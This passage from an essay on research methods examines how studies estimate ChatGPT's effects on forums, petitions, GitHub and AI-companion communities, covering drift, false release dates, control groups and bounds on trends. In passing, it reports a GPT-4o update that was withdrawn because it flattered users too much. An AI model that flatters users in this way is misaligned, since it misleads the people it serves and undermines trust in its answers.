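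Burtch and colleagues' design is less vulnerable than this. They subtracted the autumn-to-winter change in 2021–22 from the same change in 2022–23. The forum that loses 1.6 percent a month loses the same share in both periods, so the drift cancels, and so does a seasonal pattern that repeats every year.

Their design cannot account for anything that happened in only one of the two winters. If programmers had more work in the winter of 2021–22 than in the next one, they would have asked more questions, and the difference would look like an effect of ChatGPT. A control community observed over the same months would have been exposed to the same seasonal conditions and to other events that affected both communities.

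### Advice communities against hobby communities

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for controls on Reddit itself. Before computing any results, they sorted Reddit communities into four types according to what a satisfying reply would look like:

- 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, where people want a fact or a procedure that a chatbot could supply
- 29 support communities, such as r/GriefSupport, where people want a reply from another person
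- 6 curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions for the fun of the answer
- 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where people mostly share projects and photos

The hobby communities are the controls. Their members can use ChatGPT too, but they have less reason to replace a post with a chatbot conversation. Ibrahim and Zaki write that no earlier study compared affected communities over the same months with similar ones that AI cannot easily replace. The mathematics sites in the Stack Overflow study nearly fit that description, though they are separate websites with their own rules and users.

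For each community, Ibrahim and Zaki compared monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with those from December 2022 to May 2023. Using the same calendar months removes seasonal swings, which differ between types of community. From December to May, posts in support communities run almost 5 percent below their annual average, while posts in informational communities are close to theirs.

Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent. The estimate stayed between about 4 and 7 percent when any one informational community was left out. It was close to zero in the 40 percent of communities that Ibrahim and Zaki had used to explore the data, and nearly 9 percent in the 60 percent they had held back.

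The comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot. It ends just before many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest new charges for access to the site's data. A second comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, showed a 24 percent rise. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT, partly because Google had meanwhile changed how its search results used Reddit.

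### What the false release dates showed

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at their 66 false release dates. Each estimate measures how far one type of community moved relative to the hobby communities in a year without a chatbot.

| Type of community | Change at ChatGPT's release | Average at the false dates | Range at the false dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
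| Support | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

The curiosity communities are the clearest case of drift that resembles an effect. They had been losing about 18 percent of their posts every year for at least five years, relative to the hobby communities, so their 18.3 percent fall was in line with the existing trend. The fall could be mistaken for an effect because it was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and a chatbot is well suited to the questions people ask there. A smaller effect could still be present, because the design can only detect departures of about 9 percent or more from the trend.

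The support communities usually gained about 11 percent a year relative to the hobby communities, but they lost 1.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Measured against their own drift, as the curiosity communities were, they fell by about 11 percent. This would fit the idea, discussed by Ibrahim and Zaki, that people find it easier to confide in a machine that does not judge them. However, this fall is only one standard deviation of the false estimates, so it is weak evidence of any effect.

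Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that, in a study without controls from the same months, drift alone could have produced any of the published estimates. Their measurements support this for Reddit, where the support and curiosity communities moved about 30 percent apart in a typical year. They did not measure drift on Stack Overflow.

### Why correcting for drift did not help

Ibrahim and Zaki had also hoped to compare informational with support communities, to see whether people first replace other people as a source of facts or of sympathy. They gave up on interpreting the comparison because it showed a difference on most of the false dates, averaging about 10 percent.

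The obvious remedy is to estimate the drift and subtract it. They tried three alternatives to their main method on the data from before the release:

1. Give each type of community its own straight-line trend.
2. Match individual communities in pairs and compare their year-on-year changes.
3. Rank the changes, so that a few extreme months have less influence.

None of them removed the problem, and the false effects still averaged at least two thirds the size of the effect Ibrahim and Zaki were looking for. They also tested a version that measures whether the drift sped up at the release, but it was too noisy to detect anything.

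The drift was hard to subtract because it was not linear. Posts in support communities fell relative to the controls in 2020, recovered by late 2021 and then stayed level. A line fitted to the recovery would project further growth after 2022, so a series that levelled off would seem to have fallen because of ChatGPT. Communities of the same type also drifted at different rates, which a single trend for the whole type cannot capture.

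*Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* (2023) also notes that estimating a separate trend for each group uses up information and can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. Fitting these trends makes the false estimates average close to zero in the years used to fit them, whether or not the trends continue afterwards. Ibrahim and Zaki rejected this method because of that risk.

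### How a design that detects 14 percent can exclude 3.4 percent

Before seeing the data, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that the smallest fall their design had an 80 percent chance of detecting as statistically significant was about 14 percent. Yet they conclude that informational posts did not fall by more than 3.4 percent.

If posts had really fallen by 8.3 percent, as Gao and Hahn's estimate implies, Ibrahim and Zaki's design, with its standard error of 0.043 on the log scale, would produce a significant fall only about half the time. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence against such a fall. But the design would very rarely produce an estimated rise of 5.1 percent, which is more than three standard errors away from a fall of 8.3 percent.

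So the 3.4 percent limit depends on the estimate being positive, which is partly luck. If the estimate had been zero, the same standard error would have ruled out only falls larger than about 8 percent.

The limit also depends on the standard error of 0.043, which may be somewhat too small, judging by the false dates. The informational estimates at those dates had a standard deviation of 0.062, and one of them was a fall of 12 percent before ChatGPT existed. For the five false dates in December, which overlap less, the standard deviation was 0.052. Using these figures instead would move the limit to between 5 and 7 percent, which is still below 8.3 percent, but not by much. Falls of 15 or 25 percent remain well outside the limit.

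### Whether machine-written posts hide a fall

Machine-written posts could keep the total number of posts steady while people posted less. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their interval would no longer rule out an 8.3 percent fall in human posts if the share of machine-written posts had risen by about 5.1 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

To test this, they scored 274,411 posts with Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how closely a text's wording matches what a language model would predict. Such detectors often misjudge individual texts, especially those by people writing in a second language. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore compared how the average score changed in each type of community, without labelling any post as human or machine-written. A constant bias towards certain writers would cancel out in this comparison.

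To convert scores into shares of machine-written posts, the researchers asked four language models to write new posts for the titles of 300 real ones and measured how much higher the machine versions scored. The gap was 2.48 units for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.56 for GLM-5.2, which was the hardest to detect. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, the average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby communities. Dividing that rise by 2.48 gives an extra 2.1 percentage points of machine-written posts, and dividing it by 1.56 gives 3.4.

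Both figures are below 5.1, but not by much. The upper end of the interval is 4.1 for GPT-4o and between 5.4 and 6.5 for the other three models. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 points.

The threshold also depends on the 3.4 percent limit. If the limit is really 7 percent, about 1.5 points of extra machine text would hide an 8.3 percent fall, and all of their estimates exceed that. This calculation is pessimistic, because there was probably less machine text in early 2023, the period of the main comparison. Even so, hiding a 15 percent fall would take about 9 points, far more than the detector's results suggest.

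The evidence on replies is less complete. Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 comments with Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, the detector that Sourati and colleagues used, and found no extra machine-generated text in informational communities. But neither detector could reliably recognise replies by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, so the result applies only to models whose short replies are easier to detect.

### Stack Overflow may differ from Reddit

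The estimates for Stack Overflow and Reddit could both be right. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules may lead people to take a borderline question to a chatbot instead. Burtch and colleagues argue that people use Stack Overflow to exchange information but also go to Reddit's developer communities for company, which a chatbot replaces less well.

Burtch and colleagues have the best evidence that Stack Overflow and Reddit differ, because they used the same method, months and topics for both. If the Stack Overflow fall were an artifact of their method, Reddit would probably show one too, unless the error was specific to Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki's informational group includes r/learnpython and r/AskProgramming, but they report no separate estimate for programming.

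Differences between topics also suggest that ChatGPT caused the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts on Stack Overflow fell more for programming languages with more public code on the code-sharing site GitHub (correlation −0.45). ChatGPT had more training data for those languages, so it should answer questions about them better. Burtch and colleagues found a similar pattern, with large falls for Python and small ones for topics such as Amazon's cloud services, where the answer often depends on a company's private systems. A new rule that affected all of Stack Overflow equally would not explain these differences.

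Burtch and colleagues report that the decline was concentrated among newer users, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by 8 percent, compared with about 22 percent for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted Stack Overflow users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, users who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and wrote more answers. Those who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but the number of questions they asked did not change significantly.

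Regression toward the mean, the problem in the Connecticut study, could produce part of this pattern. Some people count as askers only because they had an unusual year. Kim and colleagues sorted users by the year that ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, so these people's return to normal would look like a response to the release. They tried other thresholds for the groups, but that does not address the problem. A better check would be to sort users by an earlier year and look for the same pattern at a false release date.

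### What a test of earlier trends can miss

Most of these studies defend their controls by showing that the studied and control series moved together before the release. Burtch and colleagues, for example, found no significant differences between the two years in the weeks before 30 November, but they had only about two months of data from before the release.

Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, notes that such tests have low power and so often miss a real drift, as in Manca and colleagues' simulations.

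Choosing comparisons because they pass the test can also make the bias worse. Suppose a forum gains 3 posts a month relative to its control, and the release has no effect. The last two months before the release will look level only if chance raised the earlier one, lowered the later one, or did both. When they do look level, chance has on average lowered the final month by 1.5 posts, and that month is the baseline for measuring the effect. In the first month after the release, the forum will therefore seem to have gained 4.5 posts, when the drift alone would have given 3.

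Roth's simulations, which imitate recent papers in leading economics journals, suggest that both problems matter in practice. The problems also bear on Ibrahim and Zaki, who trusted the informational comparison because it passed the check at the false dates and set aside the comparison between informational and support communities because it failed. Their check is much stronger than one based on two months of data. Still, the five December estimates average 1 percent and vary enough to allow a steady drift of about 6 percent a year in either direction. An upward drift of that size could account for the whole 5.1 percent rise, or even hide a small fall.

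One response is an equivalence test like the one recommended for false release dates. *Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* adapts this kind of test to trends before an intervention.

### Allowing for drift as large as before

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose dropping the assumption that the drift is zero. The researcher assumes instead that any drift after the release is not much larger than the drift before it and then reports the range of effects that remain possible. In one version, the limit is

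|δ(t+1) − δ(t)| ≤ M × the largest |δ(s+1) − δ(s)| before the release

Here δ(t) is the difference between the two series in period t that the release did not cause. The left side is how much that difference changes from one period to the next after the release. If M is 0, the series must run parallel. If M is 1, each change after the release can be as large as the largest one before it. ModernDiD's software guide, *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, calls this value of M a natural benchmark.

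Ibrahim and Zaki's false dates allow a rough version of this calculation, because each false estimate measures how far the informational and hobby communities moved apart in one year. The largest was −0.133 on the log scale. With M = 1, the effect of ChatGPT is therefore within 0.050 ± 0.133, or between a fall of 8 percent and a rise of 20 percent. A fall of 15 percent, the Stack Overflow average, would require a drift 1.6 times as large as any before the release, and a fall of 25 percent would require one 2.5 times as large.

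This range leaves out the sampling error in the main estimate, which would widen it. But the largest of 66 noisy estimates probably exaggerates the true drift. Software such as the R package *HonestDiD* calculates intervals that account for sampling error.

The rule is too generous for the curiosity communities because it allows drift in either direction, but theirs was downward at all 66 false dates. If their drift stayed between the 10 and 25 percent a year seen earlier, ChatGPT's effect on them was between a fall of about 9 percent and a rise of about 9 percent. Bounds like these do not settle whether there was an effect, but they show what a reader who disagrees with the estimate has to explain. For example, someone who believes that Reddit's advice communities lost a quarter of their posts to ChatGPT has to explain why the drift more than doubled that winter.

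### Countries without the tool

Communities in countries where a model is not offered can serve as controls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Russian and Chinese sites this way, but people there could reach ChatGPT through software that hides their location. The researchers found similar results without these two controls.

A website's owner can create a sharper difference by launching a tool in some countries first. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* studies Change.org, where people write petitions and others sign them or comment. In 2023 the site added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description. Three countries had full access from 2 October, eleven weeks before Australia, the control.

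The table gives the estimated effect of access during those weeks, relative to Australia.

| Measure | Usual value | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the median petition | 110 | +54 | +47 to +60 |
| School grade needed to read it | 8 | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (share of distinct words) | 0.80 | +0.049 | +0.047 to +0.050 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
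| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 points |

Petitions became about 50% longer, harder to read and more like one another. The similarity analysis was added to the preregistered plan. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool nearly one standard deviation higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness. Yet these petitions were no more likely to attract a comment. The upper end of the interval is an improvement of 1.3 percentage points, so the tool probably did not help much. The interval also includes zero, so the evidence that the tool made outcomes worse is weak.

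The intervals are too narrow because they do not fully account for how few countries the design compares. If something unusual had happened to Australian petitions that autumn, the estimate would have included it in the tool's effect. A ranking test with four countries could not give a p-value below 0.25. The countries could also have diverged during the 26 weeks of testing before the full launch.

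Other evidence makes drift an unlikely explanation for the changes in wording. A classifier built to recognise the tool's output estimated that the tool had written more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. The series ran parallel again once Australia had the tool, and a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave similar results. These checks do less to rule out drift as an explanation for the outcomes, where the estimated change is small enough that ordinary drift could have produced it.

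The researchers could not use Australia as a control for the number of petition writers, because the countries' trends already differed before the tool was introduced. They used a forecasting model instead and estimated 354 fewer writers than expected, with an interval from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. This result gives no sign that the tool brought in different writers.

As another check, they followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the second was 39 percent longer, compared with about 6 percent longer for people who had no access either time. This supports the view that the tool changed how individual people wrote.

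The comparison of outcomes is less convincing. Among people who gained access to the tool, the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25 percent from the first petition to the second, a significant drop. Among people who never had access, the odds fell by 17 percent, which was not significant. The two falls are too close to tell apart with these data. The largest fall, 34 percent, was among people who had the tool both times. Most of the decline may therefore occur with second petitions regardless of access.

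## Other events and changes in the corpus around a release

Australia was a useful control for the petition site because anything that affected petition writers worldwide that autumn would have affected Australians too. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, and several other things changed in the same months. Projecting the pre-release trend cannot remove the effect of a one-off event. Testing a false release date in an earlier year won't reveal that effect either, because the event had not yet happened.

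### Events near the release dates

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, nearly five weeks before ChatGPT came out. On 9 November Meta announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs, and other technology companies made similar cuts over the winter. The table lists these and other events that could affect studies of online text, with a comparison that would help detect each.

| Event | Date | Series it could move | Useful comparison |
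|---|---|---|---|
| Musk buys Twitter | 27 October 2022 | Posts on Twitter and on sites its users moved to | Topics on the same site that people don't take to chatbots |
| Technology layoffs | From November 2022 | Programming questions, job postings | Programming topics that ChatGPT handled badly |
| Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT-written posts | 5 December 2022 | Posts, especially answers, and their wording | Question sites without such a ban |
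| World Health Organization ends the Covid emergency | 5 May 2023 | Medical vocabulary, activity on many forums | Papers on other diseases, hobby forums |
| Reddit protest | From 12 June 2023 | Post counts across Reddit | The same topics on another site |
| Google licenses Reddit's posts | 22 February 2024 | Newcomers' posts on question forums | The same topics on another site |
| Google launches AI Overviews in the US | 14 May 2024 | Visits to websites, questions on forums | Countries that got the feature later |

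Few of these events threaten studies of vocabulary. Twitter's change of ownership, for example, cannot have made engineers write "underscore". The events matter much more for studies that count posts or measure mood.

Layoffs might also explain the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, but even the direction of their effect is uncertain. Programmers who lose their jobs stop asking about problems at work, though they may start asking about interview exercises. Burtch and colleagues compared that winter with the previous one, which came before most of the cuts, so their control would not remove the effect of layoffs. Comparing topics is more helpful. Layoffs should have reduced questions about Amazon's cloud services at least as much as questions about Python, which many students and hobbyists use, but the fall was large for Python and small for the cloud services.

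During the Reddit protest over new charges for access to the site's data, thousands of forums closed to outsiders for days or weeks, so a control forum on Reddit helps only if it closed for as long as the studied one. Reddit had also cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers relied on, in May 2023. A series that combines Pushshift with another source may therefore switch sources close to the protest, and a researcher should check the number of posts from each source by month.

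Google's licence to access Reddit's posts would not by itself change what people write there. But Reddit also became more prominent in Google's search results, which could have brought in people with questions. Hobby forums would probably gain fewer of these visitors than advice forums, so even Ibrahim and Zaki's control would not remove the effect from their later comparison.

### Releases that come days apart

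OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, before releasing GPT-4o, and followed with Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July. Google launched AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results, one day after the GPT-4o release. Even a daily series can separate events one day apart only if their effects are abrupt.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, dealt with a crowded calendar by deciding in advance where a trend could change. They collected 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering December 2022 to November 2025, and used a language model to label each post by topic. For each topic they calculated the daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only at twelve major OpenAI releases:

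share(t) = b0 + c1·max(0, t − T1) + c2·max(0, t − T2) + …

T1 is the date of one release, and c1 is the change in slope at that date. Each term is zero until its release. The fitting procedure keeps only the slope changes that clearly improve the fit. Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the posts and reported a slope change if it appeared in at least half of the resamples.

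The slopes of the trends in posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support and posts about feeling attached to it both increased when GPT-4o was released. Support posts rose from 0.7 percent of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025, and attachment posts rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. The trend in posts about AI consciousness changed slope when Advanced Voice Mode was released.

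Allowing bends only at known releases keeps the method from fitting noise, but it also guarantees that every bend will coincide with a release. Suppose attachment posts had started increasing on 21 June 2024, halfway between GPT-4o and Advanced Voice Mode. The procedure would have had to assign the change to one of them or split it between both. Resampling would not expose the error, because every resample would contain the 21 June change. The 30-day smoothing blurs the dates further. A simple check would be to allow bends at some dates between releases as well and see whether the line bends there instead.

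Dai and colleagues say they are not making formal causal claims, and they mention the memory feature as a complication. The feature is a serious alternative explanation for this topic, since people may grow attached more easily to a chatbot that remembers them.

The moderators of r/ChatGPT also changed a rule in mid-2024, which probably contributed to a fall in posts where people shared their own projects, from 4.2 percent of the forum in January 2023 to 1.7 percent in November 2025. A fall in one kind of post raises the share of every other kind. But even if project posts had disappeared entirely, the other shares would have risen by only about a twentieth, from 0.6 to 0.63 percent for attachment posts, so the rule change can't explain a sixfold rise.

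### Fixed windows around each release

Another approach is to compare a fixed window before each release with an equally long one after it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) does this with 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their chatbots. A language model labelled the attitude of each post as positive, neutral or negative. Each company's window was set by the shortest gap between two of its releases, which gave 25 days for DeepSeek, 55 for Anthropic and 104 for Google.

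For OpenAI, using the shortest gap between releases would have given a window of three days, the time between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used the second-shortest gap instead, 46 days, so the windows for the two models share 43 days. Restricting the analysis to posts that mention a single model helps only when people name the exact model, and only about 29 percent of the mentions in the full dataset specified a generation. A complaint about "ChatGPT" that month could have been about either model, or about a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users too much.

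The difference between two windows also includes any existing trend. The share of negative posts about Google's models rose by 0.101 percentage points a week over the whole period. The centres of Google's two windows are 104 days apart, so this trend alone would add about 1.5 points to the negative share after any release. The share rose by only 0.1 points after Gemini 2.5, which is a small improvement relative to the trend. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives about 0.8 points, far less than the 10.3-point rise after GPT-5.

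Long windows also include more events besides the release that could change the corpus. The windows for xAI, Musk's AI company, are 131 days long. The one after Grok 3 runs from mid-February to late June 2025 and includes most of Musk's time in the Trump administration. Positive and negative posts both increased, and Musk's politics came up repeatedly. Without a control series, such as posts about Musk's other companies, it is hard to say how much of the increase was about the model.

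### When different people start writing

A release can change who writes as well as what they write. Rahimzadeh and colleagues analyzed 119 posts from before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and 2,253 from the 25 days after, and the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Even if everyone who had posted before the release returned and wrote just as much, they would account for only about 5 percent of the later posts. The comparison is therefore mostly between a small group of early followers and newcomers, many of whom could not get into an overloaded service. The rise may be the right measure of the public reaction, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind. To show that, a researcher would need to compare the posts of people who wrote in both periods.

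The same problem arises when a dataset expands. Congressional offices that first entered the press-release data in 2025 used 0.267 unspaced em-dashes per 1,000 characters, compared with 0.192 in the offices present every year, so adding them raises the average even if no office changes its style. The effect was small. In the fixed panel that Czuma followed, the frequency rose by 0.089 between 2024 and 2025, compared with 0.101 in the full data. But a fixed panel follows offices rather than the people who write for them, so it cannot detect a change of press staff.

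Cokyasar used a similar rule for engineering journals, keeping the 229 of 256 that published at least twenty articles every year. Without it, a new journal could look like a change in how engineers write. The mix of articles can still shift within a fixed list if some journals grow faster than others, which is why Cokyasar's estimate for the marker words fell by about 10 percentage points when each journal had a constant weight.

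Missing texts can also shift the mix. Only 36 percent of the Elsevier articles in Cokyasar's data have a usable abstract, compared with 99 percent of the MDPI articles. If Elsevier had begun to share more abstracts in 2023, its authors' prose would have counted for more in the series even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Plotting the share of articles with an abstract by publisher and year would show this.

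### False breaks from dates, sampling and templates

Some breaks come from how a database stores its records. Cokyasar, for example, found articles dated 1 January because their records had no month. Suppose a journal publishes 12,000 articles in a year and 1,020 of them, the same share as in Cokyasar's data, have no month. If the rest are spread evenly through the year, the database will show 1,935 articles in January and 915 in February.

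This peak also distorts word frequencies, because articles from autumn 2023 with no recorded month are counted in January, only weeks after ChatGPT's release. If a marker word had 10 uses per 10,000 words in December 2022 and then rose by 0.5 a month, its true value in January would be 10.5. The articles without a month come from the whole year, so they would average 13.25 and lift the January figure to almost 12. The regression would then show an early jump that never happened. Counting the articles dated to the first day of each month reveals the problem, and an annual series avoids it.

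*Large Language Lovers* illustrates a sampling problem. Its interrupted time series covers a forum with over 75,000 members, but Reddit's interface returns at most 1,000 posts per query. In autumn 2025, the researchers requested the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added other posts by the same users. The newest posts probably all date from after the release of GPT-5, while many posts from before the release were included because they were popular. If popular posts are more emotional than ordinary ones, the measured mood could change even if the forum's mood did not. A researcher could test this by drawing the same number of random posts from each week of a complete archive.

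A change in templates can add or remove the marker under study. If more congressional offices had begun opening their press releases with a place line and its em-dash in 2025, the number of dashes would have risen even without chatbot use. Czuma used a program to remove these lines and checked it by comparing 300 releases with their originals by hand. The program had removed 122 of the 123 place lines that named a state and none of the writers' own prose. The share of releases with a recognisable place line stayed between 48 and 51 percent around the end of 2024, as expected if neither the format nor the extraction program had changed. Czuma also excluded everything before 2021, because an older data source handled punctuation differently.

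In WildChat, the templates came from users who repeatedly sent the same prompt. A template that supplies a tenth of the concepts makes about 1% of concept pairs identical, which was enough to cut lineage diversity to a third in the earlier example. If a few people had started using such a prompt near a version switch, diversity would have appeared to collapse. Qiu and colleagues removed the most common openings, and could also have tested the remaining risk by limiting each user to a few conversations a week.

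WildChat also has a gap of about four months in its records. Suppose a measure rises by 0.1 a month, with or without a new model. A researcher who numbers only the months that contain data will see it rise by 0.5 in one step across the gap. The researcher could then wrongly attribute the extra 0.4 to a model switch on either side of the gap. Numbering the months by the calendar prevents this, but the researcher still has to assume that the trend kept its shape during the missing months.

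Wikipedia's traffic figures show how a correction can itself cause a break. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually high traffic that appeared to come from people. It improved its bot detection rules and reclassified the visits from March to August. In October it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent compared with the same months of 2024. Figures downloaded in July would have shown more human visits in May and June than figures downloaded in November. Some of the 8 percent may also come from the change of rules, if the old rules counted similar bots as people in 2024. The safest check is to apply both sets of rules to the same months and compare the totals.

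### Taking a model away and giving it back

A release happens once, so anything else that happened that month could also explain a change in the corpus. If the model is later withdrawn and then restored, its effect should appear as two changes in opposite directions on two known dates. Suppose unrelated events push a series noticeably in the predicted direction in one month out of 20. The chance that this happens in both months is 1 in 400 if the two are independent. But a single temporary event, such as a holiday or a strike, could produce both changes, so a short withdrawal still needs a control series.

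On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country until 28 April. The regulator was not responding to anything Italian programmers had done, so regression toward the mean is not a concern. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses the ban to study 88,022 GitHub users who gave their location as Italy, France or Portugal, with the French and Portuguese users as controls. The data run from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

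Bonabi and colleagues matched the Italians with similar users in France and Portugal and compared their weekly activity in a regression that allowed for each user's usual level. They also adjusted for the number of working days in each country. This matters because the ban covered Easter and 25 April, which is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The table gives the changes in Italy relative to the controls and to the weeks before the ban.

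| Weekly measure | During the ban | After access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (new projects, code updates and proposed changes) | −6.4% (p < 0.01) | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Knowledge sharing (reviews, problem reports and discussions) | −2.8% (not significant) | +9.6% (p < 0.05) |
| Programming languages new to the user | −8.4% (p < 0.10) | +1.3% (not significant) |

Productivity fell when Italians lost ChatGPT and returned to its earlier level when they got it back, as expected if ChatGPT had raised it. Adoption of new languages followed the same path, though the evidence is weaker. Knowledge sharing hardly changed during the ban, then rose above its old level when access returned. Bonabi and colleagues nevertheless count this 9.6 percent rise as an effect of access in their abstract. They suggest that developers who regained ChatGPT had more time to help others, but the same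 developers had ChatGPT before the ban, when they shared less. Most of the rise also came in the third and fourth weeks after access returned, and an unrelated event in May could explain it just as well.

### Checking the Italian result

The return of access matters because an existing decline could account for the entire fall in Italian productivity during the ban. Productivity relative to the controls was 6 percent higher eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it, and it drifted down in between, although Bonabi and colleagues report that no earlier week differed significantly from the last one. A straight line through those eight weekly estimates falls by about 1 percentage point a week. Extended into the ban, the line averages 0.95 of the level in the last week before it, which is also the average that Bonabi and colleagues observed.

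The declining trend line could not account for the recovery, because it would have averaged about 0.91 in the four weeks after the ban, when actual productivity averaged 1.01. The line is uncertain because it comes from eight noisy estimates, but two explanations remain. Either the ban lowered productivity and lifting it restored productivity, or a decline already under way reversed at about the time that access returned. The first is simpler, and a study that stopped on 28 April could not have told them apart. Measuring against only the last four weeks before the ban gives a fall of about 4 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

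Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban earlier, with a window of four days on either side. Bonabi and colleagues report that this earlier study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. The difference is not surprising, since four days provide little data and some programming tasks take weeks.

Some Italians could have evaded the ban with software that hides their location, which would make the estimate too small. Bonabi and colleagues assume that few people had done so in the first week of the ban, and they found similar results using only that week. But a programmer can install such software in minutes, so the first week is a weak test.

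They also argue that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to turn to, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was still available in Italy. To test whether developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, they compared projects in the languages it supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others. They regard these falls as similar, and the difference isn't statistically significant, but a smaller fall in the supported languages would be expected if some developers had switched to Copilot.

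The fall was concentrated among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their productivity dropped by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban, though the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This illustrates a limit of withdrawal designs. Losing a tool in the middle of a project can disrupt work by more than the tool had added, and habits may take time to return, so the effect of removing ChatGPT may not be equal and opposite to the effect of introducing it.

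### Disruptions to AI companions

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or closed a chatbot service that people used for friendship or romance, such as the shutdown of Soulmate and the removal of erotic role-play from Replika. They modelled the 19 events that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums. Each series runs from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it.

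A single co-occurring event is much less likely to explain an average result across many separate dates. Do and colleagues also used three control forums. The forum r/movies should capture general changes in mood on Reddit, r/mentalhealth should capture news that affects discussion of mental health, and r/alexa covers a conversational device that people seldom treat as a companion. For each day, they calculated the share of posts that a classifier judged to express anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and they scored the emotional tone of grief-related language.

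Do and colleagues fit a single segmented regression to all 19 events. Each event has its own trend, level shift and slope change, but the model pulls these estimates towards a common average, so one noisy event has less influence. At the average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 21 percent. The odds for stress rose by 5.8 percent (0.2 to 12 percent), and those for suicidal thoughts by 11.5 percent (−1 to 25 percent). They reported the last result even though its interval includes zero, because they selected results by how likely the estimated direction was to be right. They found no reliable average increase in loneliness or depression.

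The increases were larger when the change removed something that users relied on to maintain the relationship. At those events, the odds of suicidal expression changed by a factor about 1.46 times as large as at the others. If the odds had stayed level at the others, they would have risen by about 46 percent at these. A general wave of anxiety on Reddit is an unlikely cause, because it would have had to coincide repeatedly with the more severe disruptions.

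How events were selected is a more serious problem. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, an event qualified only if users had a documented negative reaction to it. This resembles choosing marker words because their use rose. A study that selects updates people protested about will tend to find distress afterwards, so its average is weak evidence about updates in general. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the list may over-represent controversial events.

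Changes in who was posting could also account for part of the increase. Upset users post more after a disruption and contented users may not post, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody's mental health has changed. The controls cannot correct for this, because it happens only in the companion forums. They may also account for outside events less well than they appear to, because the model includes them as explanatory variables. In simulations by Manca and colleagues, that approach performed no better than using no control when another event coincided with the interruption.

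Do and colleagues tested the effect of each change but not of its reversal, which is only the first half of a withdrawal design. Their timelines record later reversals and relaunches, but their statistical model has one date per event and ends after two weeks. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers within days. Adding a second term for the date GPT-4o returned would show whether distress fell when people got it back or had already begun to fall.

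## The premises of a causal claim about AI's social effects

Because upset users may simply post more, a rise in distressed posts does not by itself show that anyone's mood changed. Researchers who conclude that a release changed how people write also go beyond the series, usually by combining four claims:

- The series left its trend. For example, more PubMed abstracts contained "delves" in 2024 than the earlier trend projected.
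- The release brought this about, so without ChatGPT the word would have stayed near its projection.
- The texts were written with a model, meaning that authors drafted or edited them with a chatbot.
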